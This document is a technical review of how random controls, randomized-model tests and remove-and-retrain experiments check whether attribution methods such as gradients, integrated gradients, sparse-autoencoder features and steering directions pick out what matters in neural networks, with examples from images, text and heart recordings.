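# Random baselines as a control for attribution methods used in AI safety decisions

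## What attribution methods do and what a random control tests

An attribution method scores the inputs or internal parts of a neural network by how much they matter to what the network does. The inputs may be the pixels of an image or the tokens (words and pieces of words) of a text. The internal parts may be weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards; components, such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers; or features, which are directions in the network's activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities built attribution methods for inputs, components and training data using much the same techniques under different names.

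Work on AI safety uses such scores in four ways. Editing replaces a fact or habit in the model by changing the weights that a method has picked out. Unlearning aims to remove chosen information, such as private data. The developer may update only the units that scored as important, which *SIMU* (2025) calls localization-informed unlearning. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. In an audit, an examiner treats the scores as evidence of what the model has learned, such as a reaction to a hidden trigger.

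All four assume that the items chosen by score are a better choice than some other set of the same size. A random control checks this assumption by repeating the procedure with randomly chosen items. This is necessary because almost any large intervention has an effect. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that blanked out 90 per cent of the pixels in a set of photographs, chosen at random rather than by an attribution method. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

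### Three families of methods

Gradient-based methods start from the rate at which the output changes when an item changes slightly. For example, if a model computes 3a + 0.5b and its inputs are a = 1 and b = 10, the output is 8. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, so a ranks first. Input times gradient gives 3 and 5, so b ranks first, and the two scores add up to the output. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while input times gradient measures how much each input contributed to this particular output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that on a linear model such as this, any method that satisfies a few standard axioms reduces to input times gradient.

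Real networks are not linear, so the gradient can be misleading. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, and suppose x is 2. The gradient at that point is zero, so input times gradient is also zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input, here x = 0, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The scores always sum to the difference in output between the input and the reference input, a property that Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, calls completeness.

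Gradients can also be used to score weights. *GRAIL* (2025), an unlearning method, averages the size of each weight's gradient over a dataset and treats the top k per cent in each layer as critical.

One of the simplest activation-based methods is a difference of means. Imagine a layer with only two activations. Two requests that the model refuses produce (4, 1) and (6, 1), and two that it answers produce (1, 1) and (1, 3). The means are (5, 1) and (1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, −1), a candidate direction for refusal. A developer can steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations at each new token, then check whether it refuses more often. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) builds its directions this way, from pairs of contrasting examples.

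Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply candidate directions without needing contrasting examples. An SAE is a small network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for every direction, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, trained SAEs with eight times as many directions as the layer had activations and allowed 32 to be active at once. If a direction has strength 7 on telephone numbers and 0 on other text, it is an obvious candidate for suppressing leaks of telephone numbers. But this is only a correlation, because a direction can be active without affecting what the model writes next.

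Perturbation-based methods measure effects directly by deleting or replacing part of the input or network, running the model again and recording the change. Suppose a language model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 after "The capital of France is". Removing "France" lowers the probability to 0.10, so that word gets a score of 0.70. Removing "The" lowers it only to 0.78, which gives a score of 0.02. Patching does the same kind of test inside the network. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, copies a single component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. Causal tracing, which developers have used to decide where to edit a fact, is a patching method.

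Deletion can also miss components that matter. If two components can each produce the answer alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) calls this overdetermination and describes it as common in large networks.

The choice of attribution method depends largely on how much compute it takes to score the items in question. A perturbation method needs at least one extra run per item, which is practical for the words of a prompt or the heads of a model but impractical for billions of individual weights. A gradient method scores every item in one or a few passes, so methods that rank individual weights tend to use gradients. Activations are the natural basis for scoring features and directions, though developers also score features by gradient or by deletion.

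### Four comparisons that papers mix up

A report that some method "beats the baseline" can refer to any of several experiments, and failure means something different in each.

A random control keeps the model, data and intervention fixed and changes only which items the experimenter acts on. If the attributed items do no better than the random ones, the ranking contributed nothing to that purpose, though it may still be correct in another sense. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on unlearning, distinguishes the weights associated with a piece of information from the weights that give the best result when a developer updates them. A group of weights can score highly for association and still be a poor place to intervene. Agreement between two attribution methods is no substitute for a random control. *LACUNA* (2026) calls that kind of check circular because two methods can agree and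 both be wrong.

An input-independent baseline is a ranking or map that is the same for every input. For photographs, the usual one marks the centre, where people tend to put their subject. *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2016) notes that this baseline is much harder to beat than chance. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) scored maps by how precisely they covered the object in each picture. On one photo collection, a blob fixed at the centre scored 46.7, against an average of 44.9 for one popular combination of gradient methods. A method that scores below this baseline may still point at the object far more often than a random map would, but it lacks information about the particular image beyond the general habits of photographers. An equivalent baseline for weights would be a rule that picks the same middle layers for every fact.

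An edge detector is the standard model-independent baseline. It marks places in the image where brightness changes sharply, without using the network. A heatmap that does no better than an edge detector is poor evidence of what the model learned, because someone could have drawn an equally good one without access to the model. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) compared 16 methods with this baseline on networks with planted triggers, and only occlusion, a perturbation method, consistently beat it.

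In a randomized-model test, the experimenter keeps the method but replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If the output barely changes, it must come from the architecture, the input or the method, since the random network has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues propose a formal version of this test for interpretability methods in general. Their title refers to a 2009 brain scan in which standard statistics showed responses to photographs in a dead salmon. They call correcting such artifacts a very low bar. Passing the test shows that the output depends on the weights in some way, but not that it picks out the right items.

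Passing one comparison does not mean a method will pass another. Plain gradients pass the randomized-model test, according to Bau Lab, but were no better than a random ranking of pixels in the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues. Those experiments used a random ranking and an edge detector as controls. Neither control depends on the model, which is one reason the categories are not sharply distinct.

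The word "baseline" adds to the confusion, because in much of this literature it means the reference input, not a random control. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) uses it this way, for the neutral input from which a method measures change. If that input is a black image, integrated gradients multiplies every black pixel's score by zero, so a black object receives no attribution however much the model relies on it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses the word in a third sense, for the filler that replaces deleted pixels, and shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on that filler.

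### Matching the random choice to the attributed one

A random control is informative only if the two conditions differ solely in which items are chosen. If a developer updates 5 per cent of the weights when the method selects them but only 1 per cent in the random condition, a larger effect in the first condition shows nothing about attribution, because it may come from updating more weights. Equal counts are not always enough. The top-scoring weights may all be in one layer and may be larger than average, so that zeroing them disturbs the network more than zeroing the same number of weights drawn from all layers. A matched random control therefore draws items of similar size from the same layers and applies the same strength of intervention.

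Steering a model's activations far enough in any direction will change its behaviour, which Lee and colleagues call a magnitude artifact. In their experiments on personal data, the random control changed the activations at the same token positions and by the same amount as the chosen SAE feature, but in a different direction. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to anything the model uses, so they added a stricter control that used random features from the same SAE's dictionary. In one configuration, the chosen feature had a clearly larger effect than the random directions, but 14 of 20 random features had a larger effect than the chosen one.

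Pushes of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues measure the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move, on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. For a small push of size c along a direction v, this is roughly ½c²·vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for the chosen direction and 0.25 for a random one, a push in the chosen direction disturbs the model 16 times as much as a random push of the same length. The random push must be four times as long to match it. Luo and colleagues set the length of every push this way, chosen or random, and never adjusted it based on the behaviour they wanted to change. A developer who tries many strengths for the chosen direction but only one for the random direction is making a poorly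 matched comparison.

A random control can also be too similar to the direction it is compared with. The same paper tested random directions built from the real contrasting pairs by flipping the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. About a quarter of these directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), because the pairs' differences lay largely along one line, and flipping a difference's sign keeps it on that line. If a method fails to beat partial copies of its own choice, that doesn't show its choice is no better than an unrelated random direction. Reporting the cosines, as Luo and colleagues recommend, lets a reader judge how much of the original direction remains in the control.

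### How many random draws

One random draw may be lucky or unlucky, so a control needs several. Suppose m random draws, of which b do at least as well as the method. The p-value is then

p = (1 + b)/(1 + m).

If the method's ranking is worthless, its choice is one more random draw and is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 results. The chance that it finishes among the best b + 1 is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1). This assumes that the control matches, meaning that the attributed choice would be interchangeable with the random ones if the ranking were worthless.

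With 10 random draws, the p-value cannot fall below 1/11, about 0.09, even if the method beats all of them. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and 0.01 takes 99. Published controls often use fewer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares its steering directions with five random ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, about 0.17. The study does not argue from ranks, and its main effects hardly vary from one random direction to the next, so having only five matters less. But judging a method by the size of its gap over random results requires estimating how widely those results spread, and five draws give a poor estimate. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes its effect to the specific orientation of its direction, based on a control with a single generation run, which, counted as one draw, could give a p-value of 1/2 at best.

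The p-value should be calculated as (1 + b)/(1 + m) rather than b/m, which gives exactly zero whenever no random draw matches the method. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that with 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, b/m gives about 30 genes a p-value of zero even if none has a real effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. A search through 30,000 SAE features would have the same problem. When random draws can repeat, the exact p-value is slightly below (1 + b)/(1 + m), but repeats are extremely rare among subsets of millions of weights.

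Testing multiple comparisons also increases the number of draws needed. Luo and colleagues tested one direction against three kinds of random direction at a threshold of 0.01. Their correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so with their initial 100 draws of each kind, the lowest corrected value possible was 3/101, about 0.03. They increased the draws to 320, which lowered that minimum to 3/321, about 0.009.

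### "No better than random" and "not shown to be better"

A p-value above the threshold usually means only that the experiment did not show the method to be better than random, though it is often reported as "no better than random". The experiment may have had too little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. For example, if a method's choice truly beats 98 per cent of random choices, a test with 10 random draws can never reach a p-value of 0.05. With 19 draws, the method must beat all of them, which happens with probability 0.98¹⁹, or 68 per cent, so about a third of such experiments would miss a very good method. With 99 draws, as many as four can beat the method and it will still pass, which raises the power to 95 per cent.

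More random draws do not make up for too few test cases. Suppose steering with the chosen feature works on 60 per cent of prompts and steering with a typical random feature works on 40 per cent, a difference large enough to matter to developers. With 20 prompts in each condition, the difference will be significant at the 0.05 level only about one time in four. With 200 prompts in each, it will almost always be significant.

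A claim that a method is no better than random therefore needs its own evidence. This could be a confidence interval for the difference that is narrow enough to rule out any useful advantage. Luo and colleagues suggest planting directions with a known similarity to the target and reporting how similar they must be before the test detects them. The count b can also help. If 2 of 20 random draws match the method, p is 3/21, about 0.14, and the method may well be good. If all 20 do better than the method, as happened with one of the features that Lee and colleagues tested, low power is no longer a plausible explanation for the result.

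## Image heatmaps tested by scrambling the model and by retraining it

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours each pixel of an image by its attribution score. Researchers long judged heatmaps largely by eye. If a classifier labelled a photograph "bird" and the heatmap highlighted the bird, the method seemed to work. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this judgement is unreliable. They replaced everything a network had learned with random numbers, and some popular methods still produced almost the same heatmap.

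### Scrambling the weights

The researchers mainly tested Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. For each network, they computed a heatmap, replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and computed the heatmap again. They then scrambled the next block down, and so on until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps in Inception v3. In a second version of the test, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared each new map with the original by eye and with several statistics, including the rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

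Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the patterns detected by the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a coarse, blurry map. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers scrambled. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, hardly changed either.

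In one medical example, a network had learned to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided Backprop produced virtually indistinguishable maps for that network and for a copy with entirely random weights. Anyone who took the first map as evidence that the trained network relied on sensible parts of the skeleton would have had to conclude the same about the random copy.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of scrambling, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. The outline stays visible because these methods multiply by the pixel's value, so the black background of a white digit scores 0 whatever the weights are. Suppose two pixels of the digit have the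 value 1, and their gradients are 3 and −2 in the trained network and −1 and 4 in the scrambled one. Both scores change sign, but a display of their magnitudes shows the same digit both times.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of the shuffled examples. Such a network can only guess on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape, so an analyst could easily have mistaken either map for a legitimate explanation.

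### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector and found a striking resemblance, most of all for Guided Backprop and its variants. Objects have edges, so an edge detector marks much of what a viewer already believes the classifier used.

A very small network shows how gradients can produce edges without any learning. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter with weights w over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output l at pixel (i, j), away from the border, is

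∂l/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i+k, j+m) · w(k, m), with k and m each running over −1, 0 and 1,

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. On an evenly lit patch the filter responds identically everywhere, so the nine values of a are all 1 or all 0, and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient changes. The edge therefore shows up in the map for learned and random filters alike. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they prove it only for this one.

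The test also depends on the images. If a photograph has one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, so their maps could be similar and both be accurate. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) addressed this by using images with several objects. One model learned to predict the shape in the image and another to predict the digit. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted whichever object determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so Guided Backprop passed the test.

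A method can therefore fail the test in one case and pass it in another. But the later result does not make the X-ray map reliable, because an auditor of the X-ray model needs a map that distinguishes trained from untrained networks on X-rays, and Guided Backprop did not provide one.

### Removing the top pixels and training again

A map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The obvious check is to delete the top-ranked pixels and see how far the accuracy falls, but, as the blanking experiment described earlier showed, accuracy collapses even when the deleted pixels are random. The network has had no training on images full of holes. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed training a new network on the damaged images, a procedure they named ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

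1. Train a network (they used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier) on the intact images.
2. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
3. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average.
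5. Repeat everything with a random ranking and with an edge detector.

A good ranking removes the pixels that carry the most information, so a lower accuracy is a better score.

They first tried the procedure on artificial data, in which each example had 16 numbers and only four were informative about the label. They ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless numbers, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 useless numbers were gone.

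The main experiments used ImageNet and two smaller collections, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Retraining greatly changed the results for the random control. A new network trained on ImageNet images with a random 90 per cent of the pixels removed still reached 63.53 per cent accuracy, against 76.68 per cent on intact images. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a scattered tenth of them is enough to classify most photographs.

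The table gives ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, with the top 90 per cent of pixels removed and, from a supplementary experiment, with only the top 10 per cent kept.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
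| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41 | 53.38 |

Removing the pixels that gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. The smallest of the three gaps is more than 3 points, while the random result varied by about 0.13 points between training runs, so low statistical power cannot explain the difference. Results were similar on the other two collections, except that removing the top 10 per cent of pixels ranked by Guided Backprop reduced accuracy slightly more than random removal on all three.

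SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was often even worse. On Birdsnap, a network trained without the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest (using gradients) reached 65.02 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.65 per cent for intact images and 38.12 per cent when the same share of pixels was removed at random. Two variants are SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance across the noisy maps. Both did far better than random in every test that removed a large fraction of the pixels.

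### What the retrained network can still use

An uninformative ranking should perform about as well as random removal. A method that does worse is systematically leaving useful pixels in place, which is hard to do without some information about where they are.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random result for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small image collections. They traced it to the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image, although they may be highly relevant. Suppose a classifier is undecided between two classes, cat and dog, and fur then adds 1 to its raw score for "cat" and 2 to its raw score for "dog". The probability of "cat" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so fur gets a negative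 score in a picture of a cat and stays in the image. In a picture of a dog, it gets a positive score and is removed. Fur is therefore excellent evidence of a cat in the altered dataset, and the retrained network learns to use it.

Hooker and colleagues had found a symptom of this. When they squared the scores before ranking, which in effect ignores their signs, all three basic methods became slightly better than random. But squaring alone still performed far worse than VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared.

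Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest. Under this rule, integrated gradients beat random selection on all three of their small datasets. The right-hand column of the table above shows the same reversal in the original data, where gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all do better than random. VarGrad reverses in the other direction on ImageNet, falling ten points below random, though it stays well above random on Birdsnap. Hooker and colleagues gave this experiment little weight because it separated the methods poorly. The pixels a classifier needs are a different set from the pixels that are enough for it to work, and a method that finds one set well can still be poor at finding the other.

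To reduce the computation the test needs, Cai and colleagues retrain only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the data. They run the test twice, once keeping the top-ranked pixels and once removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. A random ranking should give an area of about zero. Integrated gradients scored 20.03 and 21.67 on two datasets of small photographs, but plain gradients scored −1.44 and −0.41, which is still no better than random.

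Integrated gradients also failed on one ImageNet model, the transformer Swin-T, where the curves almost coincided with those for random pixels. The area was 3.31, compared with 21.50 on ResNet-50. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the straight path from the reference input. For example, if the output is (x₁ − x₂)², it stays at zero along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs score zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

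This defence of integrated gradients is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected from theory that integrated gradients would rank first, and they count that ranking in favour of their test. They also fill the removed pixels with the same reference input from which integrated gradients measures change, which may give that method an advantage.

### The shape of the hole

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed area. If a method marks a bird exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network can recognize the species from the outline. An accurate map then gets a poor score. Rong and colleagues described this problem in 2022 and proposed a variant called ROAD, "remove and debias", to reduce it.

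Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed area can also make an uninformative map look good. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, they compared two random controls that removed equal areas without using the model. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single randomly placed rectangle. With half of each image gone, retrained networks reached 70.99 per cent accuracy for scattered pixels and 28.15 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent gone, the figures were 61.95 and 5.33 per cent.

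The random control in ROAR removes the same number of pixels as the attribution method being tested, but scatters them across the image. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. Some of these two methods' large lead over the random control may come from compactness alone. A matched control would use random blobs as compact as the regions the method marks.

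Song and colleagues make the point general with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory according to which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let Z stand for the model and the attribution method, X for the image, A for the heatmap and Ã for a blurred copy of the heatmap, made without any further look at the model or the image. Then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X),

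where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If blurring improves a map's ROAR score, the improvement cannot come from additional information about the model.

Blurring a map usually improved its score. Song and colleagues smoothed nine kinds of map on three image collections at three removal fractions, for 81 comparisons. One type of smoothing lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of them and another in 74. ROAD did not remove the bias, since the same two types of smoothing lowered accuracy in 78 and 76 comparisons. Without any smoothing, the roughness of a method's masks accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variance in accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal fraction. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect on a small scale. Smoothing its own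 method's maps brought their ROAR score level with those of two competing methods whose maps were already smoother.

A two-pixel example from the paper by Song and colleagues shows that a map can score well without containing any information about the model. The label always equals the first pixel, and the second pixel is noise. The original map marks the first pixel for one model and the second pixel for another. Replacing both maps with a fixed one that always marks the first pixel removes all information about which model is being explained. This input-independent baseline still gets the best possible ROAR score, because in this dataset removing the first pixel destroys all information about the label.

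ROAR's bias towards blurry masks casts more doubt on a method's wins than on its losses. Scattered random pixels form a very rough mask, so the bias should have worked against the random control, yet the basic methods still lost to it. The sign problem explains those losses better. The "no better than random" verdict is therefore sound for a narrow purpose, removing pixels in order of their signed scores to destroy information about the label. It doesn't show that the scores contain no information about the model, and the keeping experiments suggest that integrated gradients scores do contain some on several networks. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report the roughness of the masks next to the scores, not to abandon ROAR.

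### Twelve methods on heartbeat recordings

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, applied both kinds of test in medicine. Their dataset contained 873,710 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 192,257 patients. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnostic classes and examined 12 attribution methods on these 90 networks.

Arends and colleagues ran the randomized-model test on one network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation, and scrambled it layer by layer, starting from the output. The correlation between the new and original maps dropped within the first three steps for all 12 methods, as fast as the network's performance. The correlation ended near zero for nine methods. It declined more slowly for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop, and some remained even when every layer was random. They describe this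 as incomplete dependence on the learned weights.

On these recordings, Guided Backprop depended considerably on the weights, whereas on photographs it had hardly responded to scrambling. Plain gradients had passed on photographs but passed only in part here. The near-zero correlation for integrated gradients and input times gradient may overstate how much their heatmaps changed, because it took account of signs. In the 2018 experiments, the signed correlation for these two methods also fell to zero while the outline of the bird remained visible.

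The maps depended on the weights but were not consistent when the network was retrained. Networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights all performed well, yet for most methods the average correlation between their maps was only 0.41 to 0.65. Arends and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may differ because the networks learned different solutions. Even so, a doctor could not treat one network's map as a discovery about the disease.

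A removal test replaced the highest-scoring 30 per cent of data points with noisy averages of their neighbours, without retraining the model. The area under the ROC curve (1 for perfect discrimination, 0.5 for guessing) fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's scores and to about 0.75 with those of most other methods, but only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM's. The published curves include no random control, so it is unclear whether 0.75 is any worse than the result of replacing a random 30 per cent.

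A separate heartbeat study, *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026), included a random baseline. Removing the 20 per cent of points ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 42.6 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for a random attribution. This supports the ranking, provided that the random points were as tightly clustered as the chosen ones.

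### What a pass permits

In the study by Arends and colleagues, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM each did well on one test and poorly on the other. SmoothGrad kept some of its pattern on a fully random network, but removing the points it identified reduced performance the most. Grad-CAM lost its pattern on the random network, as it should, but removing the points it identified had little effect.

Passing the randomized-model test shows only that a method's heatmaps depend on the model's weights for the kind of input tested. A program that turned each network's weights into a different, meaningless pattern of dots would also pass. Failing is more informative, because a heatmap that looks the same for a trained and a random network cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained one.

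When a heatmap beats random removal in ROAR, the result is mainly evidence about the data. It shows that the removed pixels held information about the label that a new network could not recover from the rest. The network under audit may have used something else. If it ignored a useful cue, a heatmap that wrongly marks that cue can still score well, because the retrained networks would have used it. To test whether a particular network relies on a particular cue, an auditor needs cases with a known answer, which experimenters create by planting the cue in the training data.

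## Finding out whether a model relies on a spurious cue

A spurious cue predicts the label in a dataset but has no real connection to it. Suppose a cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its X-rays and a general hospital does not. Most of the cancer cases come from the centre, so a network trained on both collections can do well by detecting the timestamp, but it will fail wherever the timestamp is missing. Inspectors use heatmaps to look for such faults. In a 2019 case, a heatmap for a network that told horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared more often in one class than in the other.

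Researchers who find one spurious cue with heatmaps still can't tell how many the heatmaps miss, because nobody has a list of the cues in an ordinary dataset. If they plant the cues themselves, they can count the misses.

### Planting a cue that the model has to use

Pasting a watermark onto one class of pictures does not guarantee that the network will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a similar problem in an earlier test, which paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and counted a heatmap as correct only if it marked the background. A network trained on those images could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so a heatmap that marked the animal may have been right.

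Their own procedure first makes the original picture useless:

1. Take photographs of two easily confused bird species, with 1,000 training images of each.
2. Keep each label with probability 0.5 and flip it otherwise. The label is now a coin toss, and nothing about the bird predicts it.
3. If the new label is positive, alter part of the image. The alteration is a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise or a watermark.
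4. Train a network from scratch and keep it if its test accuracy exceeds 95 per cent.

Of 100 networks, 70 passed. They must have used the alteration, since calling 95 per cent of 200 coin tosses correctly is practically impossible. Zhou and colleagues then measured how much of each heatmap fell in the region R where the alteration could appear:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in R, divided by Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels,

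where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. A correct map should have a share close to 1.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the image. SHAP measures how much the output changes when a feature takes its actual value instead of one from reference data, and averages this over the possible combinations of the other features. No method's share was consistently close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent for regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. Every method's results depended heavily on the kind of alteration.

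*How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, an article by MIT News, reports that most methods barely reached "a random baseline level of 50 percent" and that some fell below it. The random level is 50 per cent only for a region that fills half the picture, because random scores are spread evenly and a region's average share of the attribution therefore equals its share of the picture's area. SHAP's 69 per cent should be compared with 40 per cent. It is clearly better than random but still a poor guide, because almost a third of its attribution went to pixels that could not have helped. For the dimmed centre, a baseline that ignores the input and always marks the middle of the picture would also beat an even spread.

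A similar test on text gave a result much closer to chance. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Networks learned this rule with over 97 per cent accuracy. Some researchers read a network's attention weights as importance scores. On average over 11 training runs, the articles received 10.3 per cent of the total attention weight and made up 7.9 per cent of the words.

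### Absent cues and false alarms

The image methods were better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that the network had relied on its absence. A network can learn to output "negative" when the watermark is absent. The correct map for an unmarked image would then highlight the empty area where the watermark might have been. A method such as LIME can hide a watermark and record how the output changes, but it cannot easily add a missing one. A heatmap of an X-ray without a timestamp may therefore look medically sensible even though the network classified the X-ray as "healthy" because the timestamp was missing.

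Heatmaps also highlight cues that the network does not use. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the animal.

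All five methods, including integrated gradients and a form of SHAP, gave the watermark area much more importance when the test image contained a watermark, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. The watermark's presence explained more than 45 per cent of the variance in that area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3 per cent. An edge detector produced similar maps.

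The heatmaps may still be accurate for networks that had never seen a watermark, since these did somewhat worse on watermarked images and so were affected by the watermark. The case for accuracy is weaker for the second group, which performed almost the same with and without watermarks, although a network may also process a watermark in order to discount it. For either group, someone inspecting the heatmap cannot tell a harmful shortcut from a conspicuous object. The horse classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the heatmap alone was weak evidence that it did.

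Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured such false alarms on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images in one class. To test whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the cue's class. They classified networks that switched more than 85 per cent of the time as reliant, and those that switched less than 10 per cent of the time as normal.

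The table shows the structural similarity between the heatmaps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. Identical images have a similarity of 1.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
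| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain gradients pointed to the tag slightly more in networks that did not rely on it than in networks that did. For the other three methods, the scores of the two kinds of network differed by at most 0.07. Without the "normal network" columns for comparison, the scores for the reliant networks would have made the methods look successful.

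### Cues the inspector does not know about

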